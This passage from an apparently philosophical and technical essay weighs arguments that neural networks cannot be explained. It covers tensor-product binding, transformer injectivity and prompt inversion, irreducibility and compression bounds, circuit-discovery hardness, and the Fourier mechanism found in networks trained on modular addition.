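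Saba has two better replies available than the argument about 0.87. First, he could say that the network's record is the wrong kind, because nobody can name what a line such as "0.6 × 1 = 0.6" stands for. In "3 * (5 + 2)", by contrast, the 5 stands for five and the brackets show how the parts are grouped. He makes roughly this complaint in his 2024 article, where he argues that networks break their inputs into "microfeatures" that are meaningless on their own, so nobody can describe the output in terms of the original components.

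That objection is serious, and it is consistent with the point that a printout of the arithmetic explains nothing. But the objection is now that the record has no meaningful parts, which has nothing to do with irreversibility and can be tested by looking for some. Saba accepts that a group of hidden units together usually represents a recognisable feature, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, the record has at least some meaningful parts, although they are patterns across many units rather than single numbers.

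The other reply is that meaning is more than value. Saba stresses that "Paris" and "the most populous city in France" refer to the same city but aren't interchangeable, because another city might overtake Paris. Likewise, he could say that "3 * (5 + 2)" and "21" have the same value but different meanings, because the meaning of an expression includes its structure. This makes the second premise much more plausible. The argument then depends on the third premise, which has to be that a network can't hold structure in a form anyone could recover.

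### A sentence in four numbers

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how a network can hold structure in just that form. He began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method uses one vector for each thing (a "filler") and another for each position it can occupy (a "role"). For example:

- John = (1, 0) and Mary = (0, 1)
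- subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1)

If a network simply added the fillers, it would get (1, 1) both for "John loves Mary" and for "Mary loves John". Smolensky instead binds each filler to its role by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗. He then adds up the results:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| John as subject | (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
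| Mary as object | (0, 1) ⊗ (1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| "John loves Mary" | sum of the two | (1, 1, 1, −1) |

"Mary loves John" comes out as (1, −1, 1, 1), so the network can tell the two sentences apart.

To find the subject, we need an "unbinding" vector whose product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0. The vector (½, ½) works, because ½ + ½ = 1 and ½ − ½ = 0. The sentence consists of two pairs of numbers, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying each pair by (½, ½) entry by entry and adding the two products gives 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, and (1, 0) is the vector for John. The unbinding vector for the object, (½, −½), gives 0 and 1, and (0, 1) is the vector for Mary.

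Smolensky proved that this recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The example leaves out the verb "loves" because its role vectors have only two numbers each, and a third independent role would need at least three.

Recovery can also go wrong in a predictable way. A network might take a short cut and unbind with the role vector itself. If the roles are at right angles, as they are here, the result is correct except for its overall scale. If the object role were instead (1, 0), at 45 degrees to the subject role, unbinding with the subject role would return a mixture of two parts John to one part Mary.

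Saba calls decomposing a vector "undecidable" because there are infinitely many ways to do it. Infinitely many pairs of vectors do add up to (1, 1, 1, −1), but only one choice of fillers fits once the role vectors are known. "Undecidable" is also the wrong word, because in computer science it describes problems that no algorithm can solve in every case. Here, an algorithm can find the fillers with a few multiplications and additions.

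So the third premise is false as a claim about all networks. But Smolensky chose these vectors himself. His proof shows that networks can store structure in a recoverable form, and it leaves open whether training ever produces networks that do. A researcher studying a trained network would also have to discover its role vectors, if it has any.

### Whether the stored parts do any work

The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave a more general version of the reply in 1990. He distinguished two ways for a representation to have parts. In the Classical way, the parts are physically present in the whole, as the word "Mary" is in "John loves Mary". In the other way, which he called functional, reliable procedures can build the whole from the parts and recover the parts from the whole. For example, we can store the pair (3, 5) as 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944. Neither a 3 nor a 5 appears in 1,944, but we can recover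 both by counting how many times it divides by 2 and by 3. Functional compositionality is therefore invertible, which meets the requirement in Saba's second premise.

In the same year, David Chalmers trained a network to turn sentences from active to passive. Another network had already compressed each sentence into a single vector. Chalmers's network converted the vector for the active sentence directly into the vector for the passive one, without first extracting the words. This suggested that a network can use the structure of a sentence even when its words aren't present as separate symbols.

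Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied, also in 1990, that recoverable parts aren't enough. When a Classical machine writes "A&B", it also writes "A", so the "A" is present and can cause what happens next. In Smolensky's scheme, the network's activations are (1, 1, 1, −1), which don't include John's vector (1, 0), and Fodor and McLaughlin argued that an absent part can't cause anything. They also objected that someone could just as easily build an unsystematic network, so Connectionism still doesn't explain why minds are systematic.

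Neither side persuaded the other. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that no major supporter of the Classical view had conceded in print. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) was still arguing that Smolensky's solution didn't work. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* takes a middle position, holding that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers don't refute their conclusion.

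The complaint about causes matters because a state that the network never uses can't explain its behaviour. Researchers can test the complaint by changing the state and checking what happens. Adding (−1, −1, 1, 1) to the vector for "John loves Mary" replaces John with Mary as the subject. The result is (0, 0, 2, 0), which unbinds as "Mary loves Mary". Suppose a later layer outputs answers to "Who is doing the loving?" and "Who is loved?" If the change switches the first answer from John to Mary and leaves the second the same, then the identity of the subject affects what the network does.

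The four numbers are the real cause, as Fodor and McLaughlin could insist, in the sense that voltages are the real cause of what a laptop does, but people can still explain the program the laptop is running.

The complaint about systematicity has lasted better. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that Smolensky himself accepted that symbolic systems are systematic with essentially no extra work, while making networks systematic takes considerable ingenuity. They think networks still haven't met this challenge, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise argues that networks still lack the systematic compositionality of humans.

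Goodale and Mascarenhas mainly criticize a 2023 *Nature* paper by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained a transformer on many small artificial languages. Each language has four words for coloured discs and three words for operations on them. In one language, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the preceding disc three times". The network is given some examples and then has to interpret a new combination containing a disc word that has so far appeared only on its own. Lake and Baroni reported that their training method gave the network human-like systematicity.

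Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network struggles with rules only slightly outside its training. For instance, the training languages never produced more than eight discs, so "repeat five times" was a possible rule but "repeat nine times" wasn't. They also found that the network behaved unsystematically on many problems of the kind it had trained on. They object that even good performance wouldn't be enough, because Lake and Baroni don't say how their method guarantees or explains systematicity.

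These results are evidence against treating such a network as if it had learned a tidy set of rules, but they don't show that it can't be explained. The list of four sentences isn't systematic either, and it is trivial to explain. An explanation of an unsystematic network would probably be longer, with more clauses and exceptions, but it could still have meaningful parts.

### Different prompts, different states

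A designer chose Smolensky's vectors, so Saba could still argue that trained networks lose their inputs. His 2024 article says that once a network has distributed the components of an input, the originals "are lost". Many researchers assumed something similar about transformers, because several of their operations can give the same output for different inputs.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved otherwise for transformers that read text from left to right, as chatbots do. Injective means that different inputs always give different outputs. The inputs here are prompts, and the output is the model's final vector at the last position of the prompt. The theorem holds with probability one under these assumptions:

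- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- The model's components are real-analytic functions, which are very smooth (near any point, a power series reproduces them exactly).
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a model with a single weight, θ. Suppose one prompt leads to the state θ² and another to the state 3θ − 2. The two states coincide only if θ² − 3θ + 2 = 0, so θ must be 1 or 2. A θ drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equaling either value.

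A real transformer has billions of weights, but the same reasoning works. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch off the rest of the network and give the two tokens different vectors. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head to copy information from the first position where they differ. So for each pair of prompts, the settings that give both the same final state have no volume. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the settings that do this for at least one pair have no volume either.

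The proof must also show that training can't move the weights into this thin set. Each step of gradient descent maps every point in the space of possible weights to a point in the same space. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this map can stretch and bend regions but can't flatten a region with volume into one without, apart from exceptions that themselves have no volume. Weights that start out random therefore avoid the collisions with probability one after any finite number of steps.

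The assumptions exclude some networks. A ReLU isn't real-analytic because it has a corner at zero, so the theorem applies only to networks with smoother functions such as GELU. Somebody could also create collisions deliberately, for example by giving two words in the vocabulary the same vector. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. It sets no minimum distance between two states, so rounding might in principle merge them.

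Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared the final states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons per model. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its states was below 0.000001, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added each token in the vocabulary to them in turn. This gave, by their count, over 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. They also found none when they stored the weights less precisely, with 4 or 8 bits each.

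They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the states it produced. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and goes on to the second. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

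*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a different algorithm on GPT-2. The algorithm recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% in a slower setting that considered more candidates for each token. Most of its mistakes involved common function words, and it seldom got content words wrong. In the paper's comparison, the published SIPIT code recovered all the prompts.

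### What recovering the prompt leaves unexplained

SIPIT needs the states at every position in the prompt. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to do this to future work. It may be very hard. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct texts of up to 512 tokens from the last state of small language models. The decoders got about 5% of the tokens right, barely more than the 4.7% they got right with untrained models. The same approach recovered up to 77% from the states of a network trained specifically to store its input.

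The two results are compatible because two prompts can have different states even if the difference is too small or too tangled for any practical decoder to use. Badger expects this, because predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier tokens, so training does little to keep the rest in an accessible form.

The theorem refutes the claim that transformers literally lose their inputs, but it shows very little about what transformers do with those inputs. It holds for transformers with random weights as well as trained ones, and those with random weights have learned nothing that a semantic explanation could describe.

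Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that injectivity gives interpretability a sound foundation, because a probe's failure to find some information about the prompt can't mean that the information is missing. That is right, but injectivity also makes a successful probe less informative. If the final state identifies the whole prompt, it contains information about every property of the prompt, such as its length, the number of commas, or whether its third word rhymes with "cat". All these properties meet Harding's information condition in principle, whether or not the network uses them. To find out which of them explain the network's answer, researchers have to show which ones it uses.

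An explanation also needs the steps between the prompt and the answer. The prompt "3 * (5 + 2) =" doesn't show whether the network added 5 and 2 first, multiplied out the brackets, or remembered the answer from its training data.

### Saba's predictions of permanent failure

Saba's 2024 article also contains testable predictions. He writes that networks will "never" manage the kind of reasoning that planning and real language understanding require, and that neither larger models nor different training data will help, because the obstacle is the architecture. If this were true, it would support his picture of networks as look-up tables, but it wouldn't make them unexplainable, because a system that fails at planning can still be explained.

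His planning example is a sliding puzzle with eight tiles in a three-by-three frame, which he gave to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. He reports that neither reached the goal and that their intermediate steps made no sense. He gives no scores, and says that readers would see the same with any other starting and final positions. That isn't a fair test as it stands, because sliding the tiles from any given start can reach only half of the 362,880 possible arrangements.

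The architecture of neural networks doesn't prevent them from solving this puzzle. For a given goal, a table with the best move for each of the 181,440 arrangements would solve it every time. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves noted that people can wire networks to compute virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs with enough units, so a network could contain that table. If Saba replied that following a table isn't planning, then a network could solve the puzzle without planning, and a lack of planning wouldn't imply the failure he predicted.

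Saba's main language example is a sentence about visiting Barcelona when it won over Real Madrid and was getting ready to vote for independence. The name refers to a city, a football team and a population of voters, which linguists call copredication. He reports that every model he tested identified the geographical location as the winner of the match. He thinks models will always fail at this, because there are infinitely many such sentences and no training set can contain them all.

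This last step assumes what it is supposed to show. There are also infinitely many sums, and AG1 handles them because it has a rule. The dispute is over whether a network can learn something that works like a rule or can only look up similar examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas's 2026 results give Saba some support, since the network they tested did badly on rules just beyond its training. But it was a transformer trained on a small artificial task, and one network's failures can't show that all networks must fail. The mistakes of two models from 2024 also show little about the models of 2026. One model that reliably handles new puzzles or new sentences of the Barcelona kind would be enough to refute a prediction of permanent failure.

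One of Saba's predictions conflicts with the theorem from 2025. He says that networks work "by value", so they always treat two expressions for the same thing as interchangeable. His example is Guimarães, the ancient capital of Portugal. John may want to know where the ancient capital of Portugal is without wanting to know where Guimarães is, because he may not know they are the same place. Saba thinks a language model must miss this difference. But the two versions of the sentence are different prompts, so a transformer that meets the theorem's assumptions almost surely represents them by different states, and its architecture doesn't force it to treat them alike. Whether a trained model draws the right conclusions from the difference depends on what it has learned.

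## The argument that learned computation is too complex to summarise

Saba thinks that networks destroy the meaningful parts an explanation needs. Other critics argue, for several different reasons, that even if those parts survive, what a network learns is too complicated for any summary a person could follow.

### Processes that happen to work

Stephen Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, bases his argument on cellular automata. A simple cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In Rule 90, for example, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and white otherwise. If we start with a single black cell, we can find the row after 1,024 steps without working out the rows in between. Whenever the number of steps is a power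 of two, exactly two cells are black, and they lie that many cells to the left and right of the starting cell.

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. At each step, a cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, and otherwise it copies its left neighbour. Starting from one black cell, the central column runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern. No comparable shortcut is known for this column, so we have to run the automaton to find the central cell's colour after 1,024 steps. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its result with much less work than the process itself takes.

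Wolfram thinks that training typically produces processes like this. In one experiment, he used automata with three colours, so that each rule was a table of 27 outcomes. The goal was a pattern that survived for exactly 40 steps and then died out. A program changed one random entry in the table at a time and discarded any change that moved the lifetime further from 40. The program reached the goal by many different routes, and none of the resulting rules seemed to him to use a clear mechanism. In a similar system with a goal of 50 steps, he could easily construct a simple solution by hand, but the random search usually found a complicated one instead.

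Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. We can trace every step a trained network takes, but he doesn't expect a higher-level account of why those steps give the right answer. He also thinks forcing networks to be understandable would make them much less powerful.

The experiments show that a simple task with a simple solution can lead to a complicated learned mechanism. They are weaker evidence that the mechanism is irreducible, because Wolfram judged this mainly from pictures of the automata at work. A picture of a laptop's memory would look just as chaotic to someone who didn't know what program was running.

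Irreducibility is also different from lacking a short description. Rule 30 can be described in one sentence, although nobody knows how to get to a later step without computing the steps before it. In a printed table of random numbers, we can look up the thousandth entry immediately, but no description much shorter than the table gives all the entries. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a single prediction involves no long run to skip. People who want a transformer explained mostly want a short account of what the layers do, and irreducibility alone doesn't rule that out.

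### Systems that nobody designed

The policy writer Dean Ball compares neural networks to markets in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Both are emergent orders, organised systems that develop without a central organiser. Ball takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek and extends it to crystals, evolution and brains. He thinks such systems almost always resist rational interpretation, because they come from a long search for whatever works rather than from a coherent plan. He therefore expects limits on how far any neural network can be explained, even one far simpler than the leading models.

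But people can explain many things that nobody planned. A failed harvest can explain why the world price of wheat went up, and physiologists can explain how the heart pumps blood. Markets are hard to predict exactly, though, and this is closer to what Ball has in mind. He objects to regulators demanding perfect explainability, but he expects engineers to make networks fairly or even very predictable. He also says that sparse autoencoders have worked better than he would have guessed two years earlier.

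Ball also raises a more specific worry by quoting Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who suggests that most of a network's features might be too rare for researchers to detect. Olah calls these features a kind of "dark matter". If he is right, researchers could understand a long list of features and still be missing most of what the network represents.

### Networks that draw lines between examples

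Daniel Elton argued in 2020 that deep networks mostly interpolate between their training examples instead of extracting a few general rules. If so, the rules that people read into these networks may sound plausible but don't describe how the networks work.

A tiny network shows what he means. Suppose the training examples are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the right answers are their squares, and the trained network computes:

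ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

The network draws straight lines between neighbouring examples and extends the last line beyond 3. It correctly gives 0, 1, 4 and 9 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and for 2.5 it gives 6.5, close to the true square of 6.25. These results might suggest that it has learned to square numbers, but for 5 it gives 19 instead of 25.

Elton's warning is right about this network, but the network can still be explained. "It joins the examples with straight lines" is a short and accurate explanation, and it correctly predicts the 19. We can also keep the rule about squares if we say where it holds. Between 0 and 3, the network's answer is never more than 0.25 away from the true square.

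Interpolation is harder to define for photographs. The pixel-by-pixel average of two pictures of cats looks like a double exposure, not a third cat. A network that recognises new cats by interpolating must therefore compare pictures by properties other than their pixel values. A semantic explanation would have to describe those properties, and calling the process "interpolation" doesn't tell us whether people could understand them.

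### Too much detail to compress

Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network holds too much detail to compress into something a person could grasp. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a similar argument in 2025. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about as much as the text of 16,000 long books.

The number of weights can exaggerate how much there is to explain, though. If engineers added a million neurons to a network and multiplied all their outputs by zero, the file would be much larger, but there would be nothing new to explain about the network's behaviour.

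The argument is more convincing when applied to the facts a model has stored. Suppose a model can give the birthdays of 100,000 people. The dates follow no pattern, so a complete description of the model must include them all, which takes about 100 kilobytes even with the best compression. But we can still summarise how the model retrieves a date as "it finds the person's name and returns the stored date".

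A complete description of a knowledgeable model has to be long, but a short description of how it uses its knowledge might still be true. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that a real network doesn't keep its facts and procedures apart, because the same weights may serve for both. They may well be right, but researchers have to look inside networks to find out, because a model's size doesn't show whether the two are separate.

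Being short doesn't make a description understandable either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand.

### What a shorter description must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the compression argument into mathematics. Rao treats a model f and its explanation g as functions from inputs to outputs. The complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). The central theorem is:

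If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

Here c is a constant that depends only on the machine that runs the programs. To prove the theorem, suppose g and f agree on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) is at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

This holds for every function that a computer can compute, including those computed by neural networks and pocket calculators. It also rules out much less than it may seem to. For example, a model might answer "yes" to everything except one particular number with 1,000 random digits. A program for this model has to contain that number, which takes about 3,300 bits. The explanation "it always answers yes" is much shorter, so by the theorem it must be wrong somewhere, but it is wrong only for that number.

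The theorem also gives no way to work out how long an exact explanation of a given network has to be. The file of weights and a program to run them set an upper limit on K, the length of the shortest program, but that program might be far smaller, and no general method can find its length.

Rao also has results on how quickly explanations grow. One concerns functions whose inputs run from 0 to 1 and whose output can't change faster than a certain rate. We can describe any such function approximately by dividing the space of inputs into boxes and listing one output for each. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 boxes, but a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and needs 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes, far too many to list. Many functions don't need such a list, though. For example, the average brightness of the 784 pixels can be described in one line. Rao states a lower limit on the error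 of short explanations as though it applied to every function of this kind, but it can apply only to the hardest ones, because a function that always outputs zero has a short explanation with no error.

Functions with random outputs are hard to summarise. If a coin toss decides the answer for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of 20 yes-or-no inputs, the resulting function almost certainly has no description much shorter than the full list of answers. Rao argues that a much simpler explanation will also be wrong on a substantial share of the inputs. A network that does well on new data can't be random on all inputs, because past coin tosses don't help predict future ones. It could still behave almost randomly on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

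Rao also finds that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to hold near one input. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 61, and the score changes by at most 2 points for every £1,000 change in income. Then "the score is 61" is correct to within one point for any income within £500 of the applicant's, if nothing else changes. That is short and accurate, but it doesn't explain why the score is 61. Rao's definition only requires an explanation to match the model's outputs, so these theorems don't establish how long an account of the model's internal steps would have to be.

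### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit for some behaviour, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are switched off. Even 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, which is too many to test one by one.

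Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the task are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard, and "easy" means that an algorithm can always finish within such a time.

| Task | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
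|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | Hard | Probably harder still |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| Find a few neurons to overwrite so that the network gives the output for a different input | Hard | Hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential to it | Easy | Unknown |
| Find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another | Easy | Unknown |

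The hard tasks stay hard for networks with few layers. No efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size, either.

By contrast, a simple procedure finds a sufficient circuit with one essential neuron. It switches off the neurons one at a time until the output changes, then switches the last one back on. The neurons still on are sufficient, and the last one is essential to this circuit, but many of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think a well-known automated method, which also removes components one by one, is suited to finding circuits of this kind rather than the smallest ones.

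Finding a circuit can be hard even when checking it is easy. If somebody proposes a sufficient circuit for one input, a researcher can run it once and compare its output with the network's. There is no such quick check for all inputs, since even 784 pixels that are each black or white give 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why some circuits match a network on the tested data but fail on other data. Cryptographers have also shown that some networks can have properties that no efficient inspection would reveal.

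### From the worst case to trained networks

All these hardness results are about the worst case. A proof that a task is NP-hard shows how to translate a problem already known to be hard into that task. Such a proof guarantees that some perceptrons are hard to search, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

People often solve NP-hard problems in practice. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Programs for this problem work reasonably well on many practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the search for a sufficient circuit on a given input can be efficiently translated into a satisfiability problem, and they suggest using these programs.

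They accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say that the evidence so far is against it. Existing search methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour, and often return circuits that don't behave like the network. This is some evidence that the search is hard in practice, but it could also be that the methods are crude, or that the behaviour depends on so much of the network that no small circuit exists.

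Researchers also may not need the smallest circuit. If 50 neurons are enough and a researcher finds a circuit of 60 that includes them, the larger circuit still reproduces the behaviour. But even a perfect search would return only a list of neurons, and someone would still have to work out what they represent.

### Describing a gas without following its molecules

Scientists often explain systems that are far too complicated to follow in detail. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody can track their collisions, but we can predict that halving the air's volume at the same temperature will roughly double its pressure. The explanation is true even though it leaves out almost everything about the individual molecules.

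Even Rule 30 allows some predictions of this kind. The left and right edges of its pattern each move outwards by exactly one cell per step, so we know without running it that the pattern will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps.

Wolfram accepts this point. He says that every irreducible system has "pockets of computational reducibility", and gives the large-scale behaviour of gases as an example. He doubts whether the pockets in a neural network involve anything we care about. Knowing the width of Rule 30's pattern doesn't help us predict the colour of its central column. Similarly, the error of a large network often falls along a smooth curve during training, but we may not be able to learn from the curve how the network processes information.

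Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that researchers who understand a network's small parts may not be able to combine that knowledge into a higher-level explanation, much as it is hard to derive biology from particle physics. They also agree with Dmitry Vaintrob that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. The network that seemed to square numbers is an example. It does not square its input in general, but for inputs between 0 and 3 its output is within 0.25 of the square. Leaving out detail is harmless if the explanation includes a range and a margin of error.

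### The case for optimism

The weak form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand most of a system's important behaviour, and the strong form is that they can understand all of it. The strong form assumes plenty of time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory, so it doesn't require anyone to hold a whole network in mind at once.

They compare the idea to universal Turing machines, any of which can simulate any other given enough time and memory. They hope to show that some minds are universal in a similar sense, able to understand any other intelligence of the same "explanatory complexity class". But they leave defining this class to future work, so nobody can test the strong form yet.

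A person who worked through a language model's arithmetic by hand would simulate the model without understanding it. The principle therefore requires people to be universal in some stronger sense, and the theory of computation doesn't show that they are.

The weak form is easier to make precise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could refer to variance explained, the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. But if Olah's dark matter exists, an explanation might account for most of the variation on ordinary text and still miss most of the network's features.

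### Evidence that would favour each side

Both sides make claims about how quickly an explanation's error shrinks as the explanation gets longer. Rao defines this trade-off exactly, as the smallest error that any explanation of a given length could achieve. Nobody can compute it for a real network, but researchers can record the length and error of the best explanations they have found. For the model that almost always outputs "yes", an explanation of a few words removes nearly all the error. For a function with random outputs, the error stays large until the explanation is a substantial fraction as long as the full list of outputs.

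The critics' case would be stronger if explanations of many trained networks had to grow almost as fast as the networks to stay equally accurate. Repeated failures to explain very small networks would also help their case, because size couldn't account for those failures, and some tiny models do remain unexplained. A single failure is weak evidence, since someone more skilled might succeed later.

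The optimists need short explanations that make successful predictions. Researchers should write down each explanation in advance, with its range and margin of error, then test it on new inputs and by intervening inside the network. The optimists' case would be much stronger if explanations of the same behaviour stayed about equally short as models grew. Researchers have found many understandable features in large models, which is a start, but a list of these features doesn't show how much is missing.

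The value of an explanation also depends on its purpose. "It always answers yes" is an excellent summary for predicting that model's next answer, but it is useless to a safety inspector looking for the one input that makes the model output "no".

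## What networks trained on arithmetic turned out to compute

Very small networks that do arithmetic provide the clearest test of whether a trained network can be explained. A network needs only a few hundred neurons to learn the task, researchers can test it on every possible question, and mathematicians already know several procedures for finding the answers.

Much of this research uses modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 7 does the same with the numbers 0 to 6, so 5 + 4 = 2.

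In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Copying the answer to the most similar training example, as Saba's look-up robot does, would not have worked, because changing either number by one changes the answer.

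### Adding angles

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places the numbers at equal distances around a circle and adds their angles. Modulo 7, neighboring numbers are about 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The sum is 462.9°, or one full turn plus 102.9°, which is the angle of 2.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines two angles by the usual identities:

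cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities then give −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine for 2.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the score is cos(2π(9 − c)/7), which peaks at c = 2. The network can also use circles with other frequencies. At frequency 2, neighbouring numbers are two steps apart on the circle, so the angle inside the cosine doubles.

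| c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but two give it a much bigger lead over the wrong answers. That lead matters more with 113 numbers. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99.

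### The evidence for the circle

A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the vectors the network had learned for the 113 numbers, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength, and the later parts of the network used just five of them.

They then compared the rest of the network with the formulas. The output weights read almost entirely from ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine direction for each frequency. Along each of these directions, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93% to 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity.

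Interventions on the network supported the same account. The network's loss is close to zero when it puts nearly all its probability on the right answer, and would be 4.73 if it guessed evenly among the 113 possible answers. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing, while keeping only those ten halved it. So the network computed its answers using the parts that the explanation covers, and the rest was noise that made it slightly less accurate.

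The explanation also showed that the network's sudden jump in accuracy on unseen pairs followed a long, gradual change inside it. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would do with only the five key frequencies, and how well it would do on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes it memorised answers, much like Saba's look-up table, and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 it relied on them more and more, but its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance improved only after weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, had begun to remove the memorised answers.

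Nanda and colleagues had shown that the summed angles appear in the ReLU neurons' activity, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they never explained how the neurons compute this part of the formula.

### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer network to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had its attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but they worked differently, and the circles alone would not have revealed the difference.

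The standard transformer added angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The other network used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Modulo 7, for example, 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 all equal 2, and their midpoints lie on one line through the circle's centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network can compute the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

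The Clock algorithm has to multiply activations, which a transformer can do with attention. The Pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, and two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

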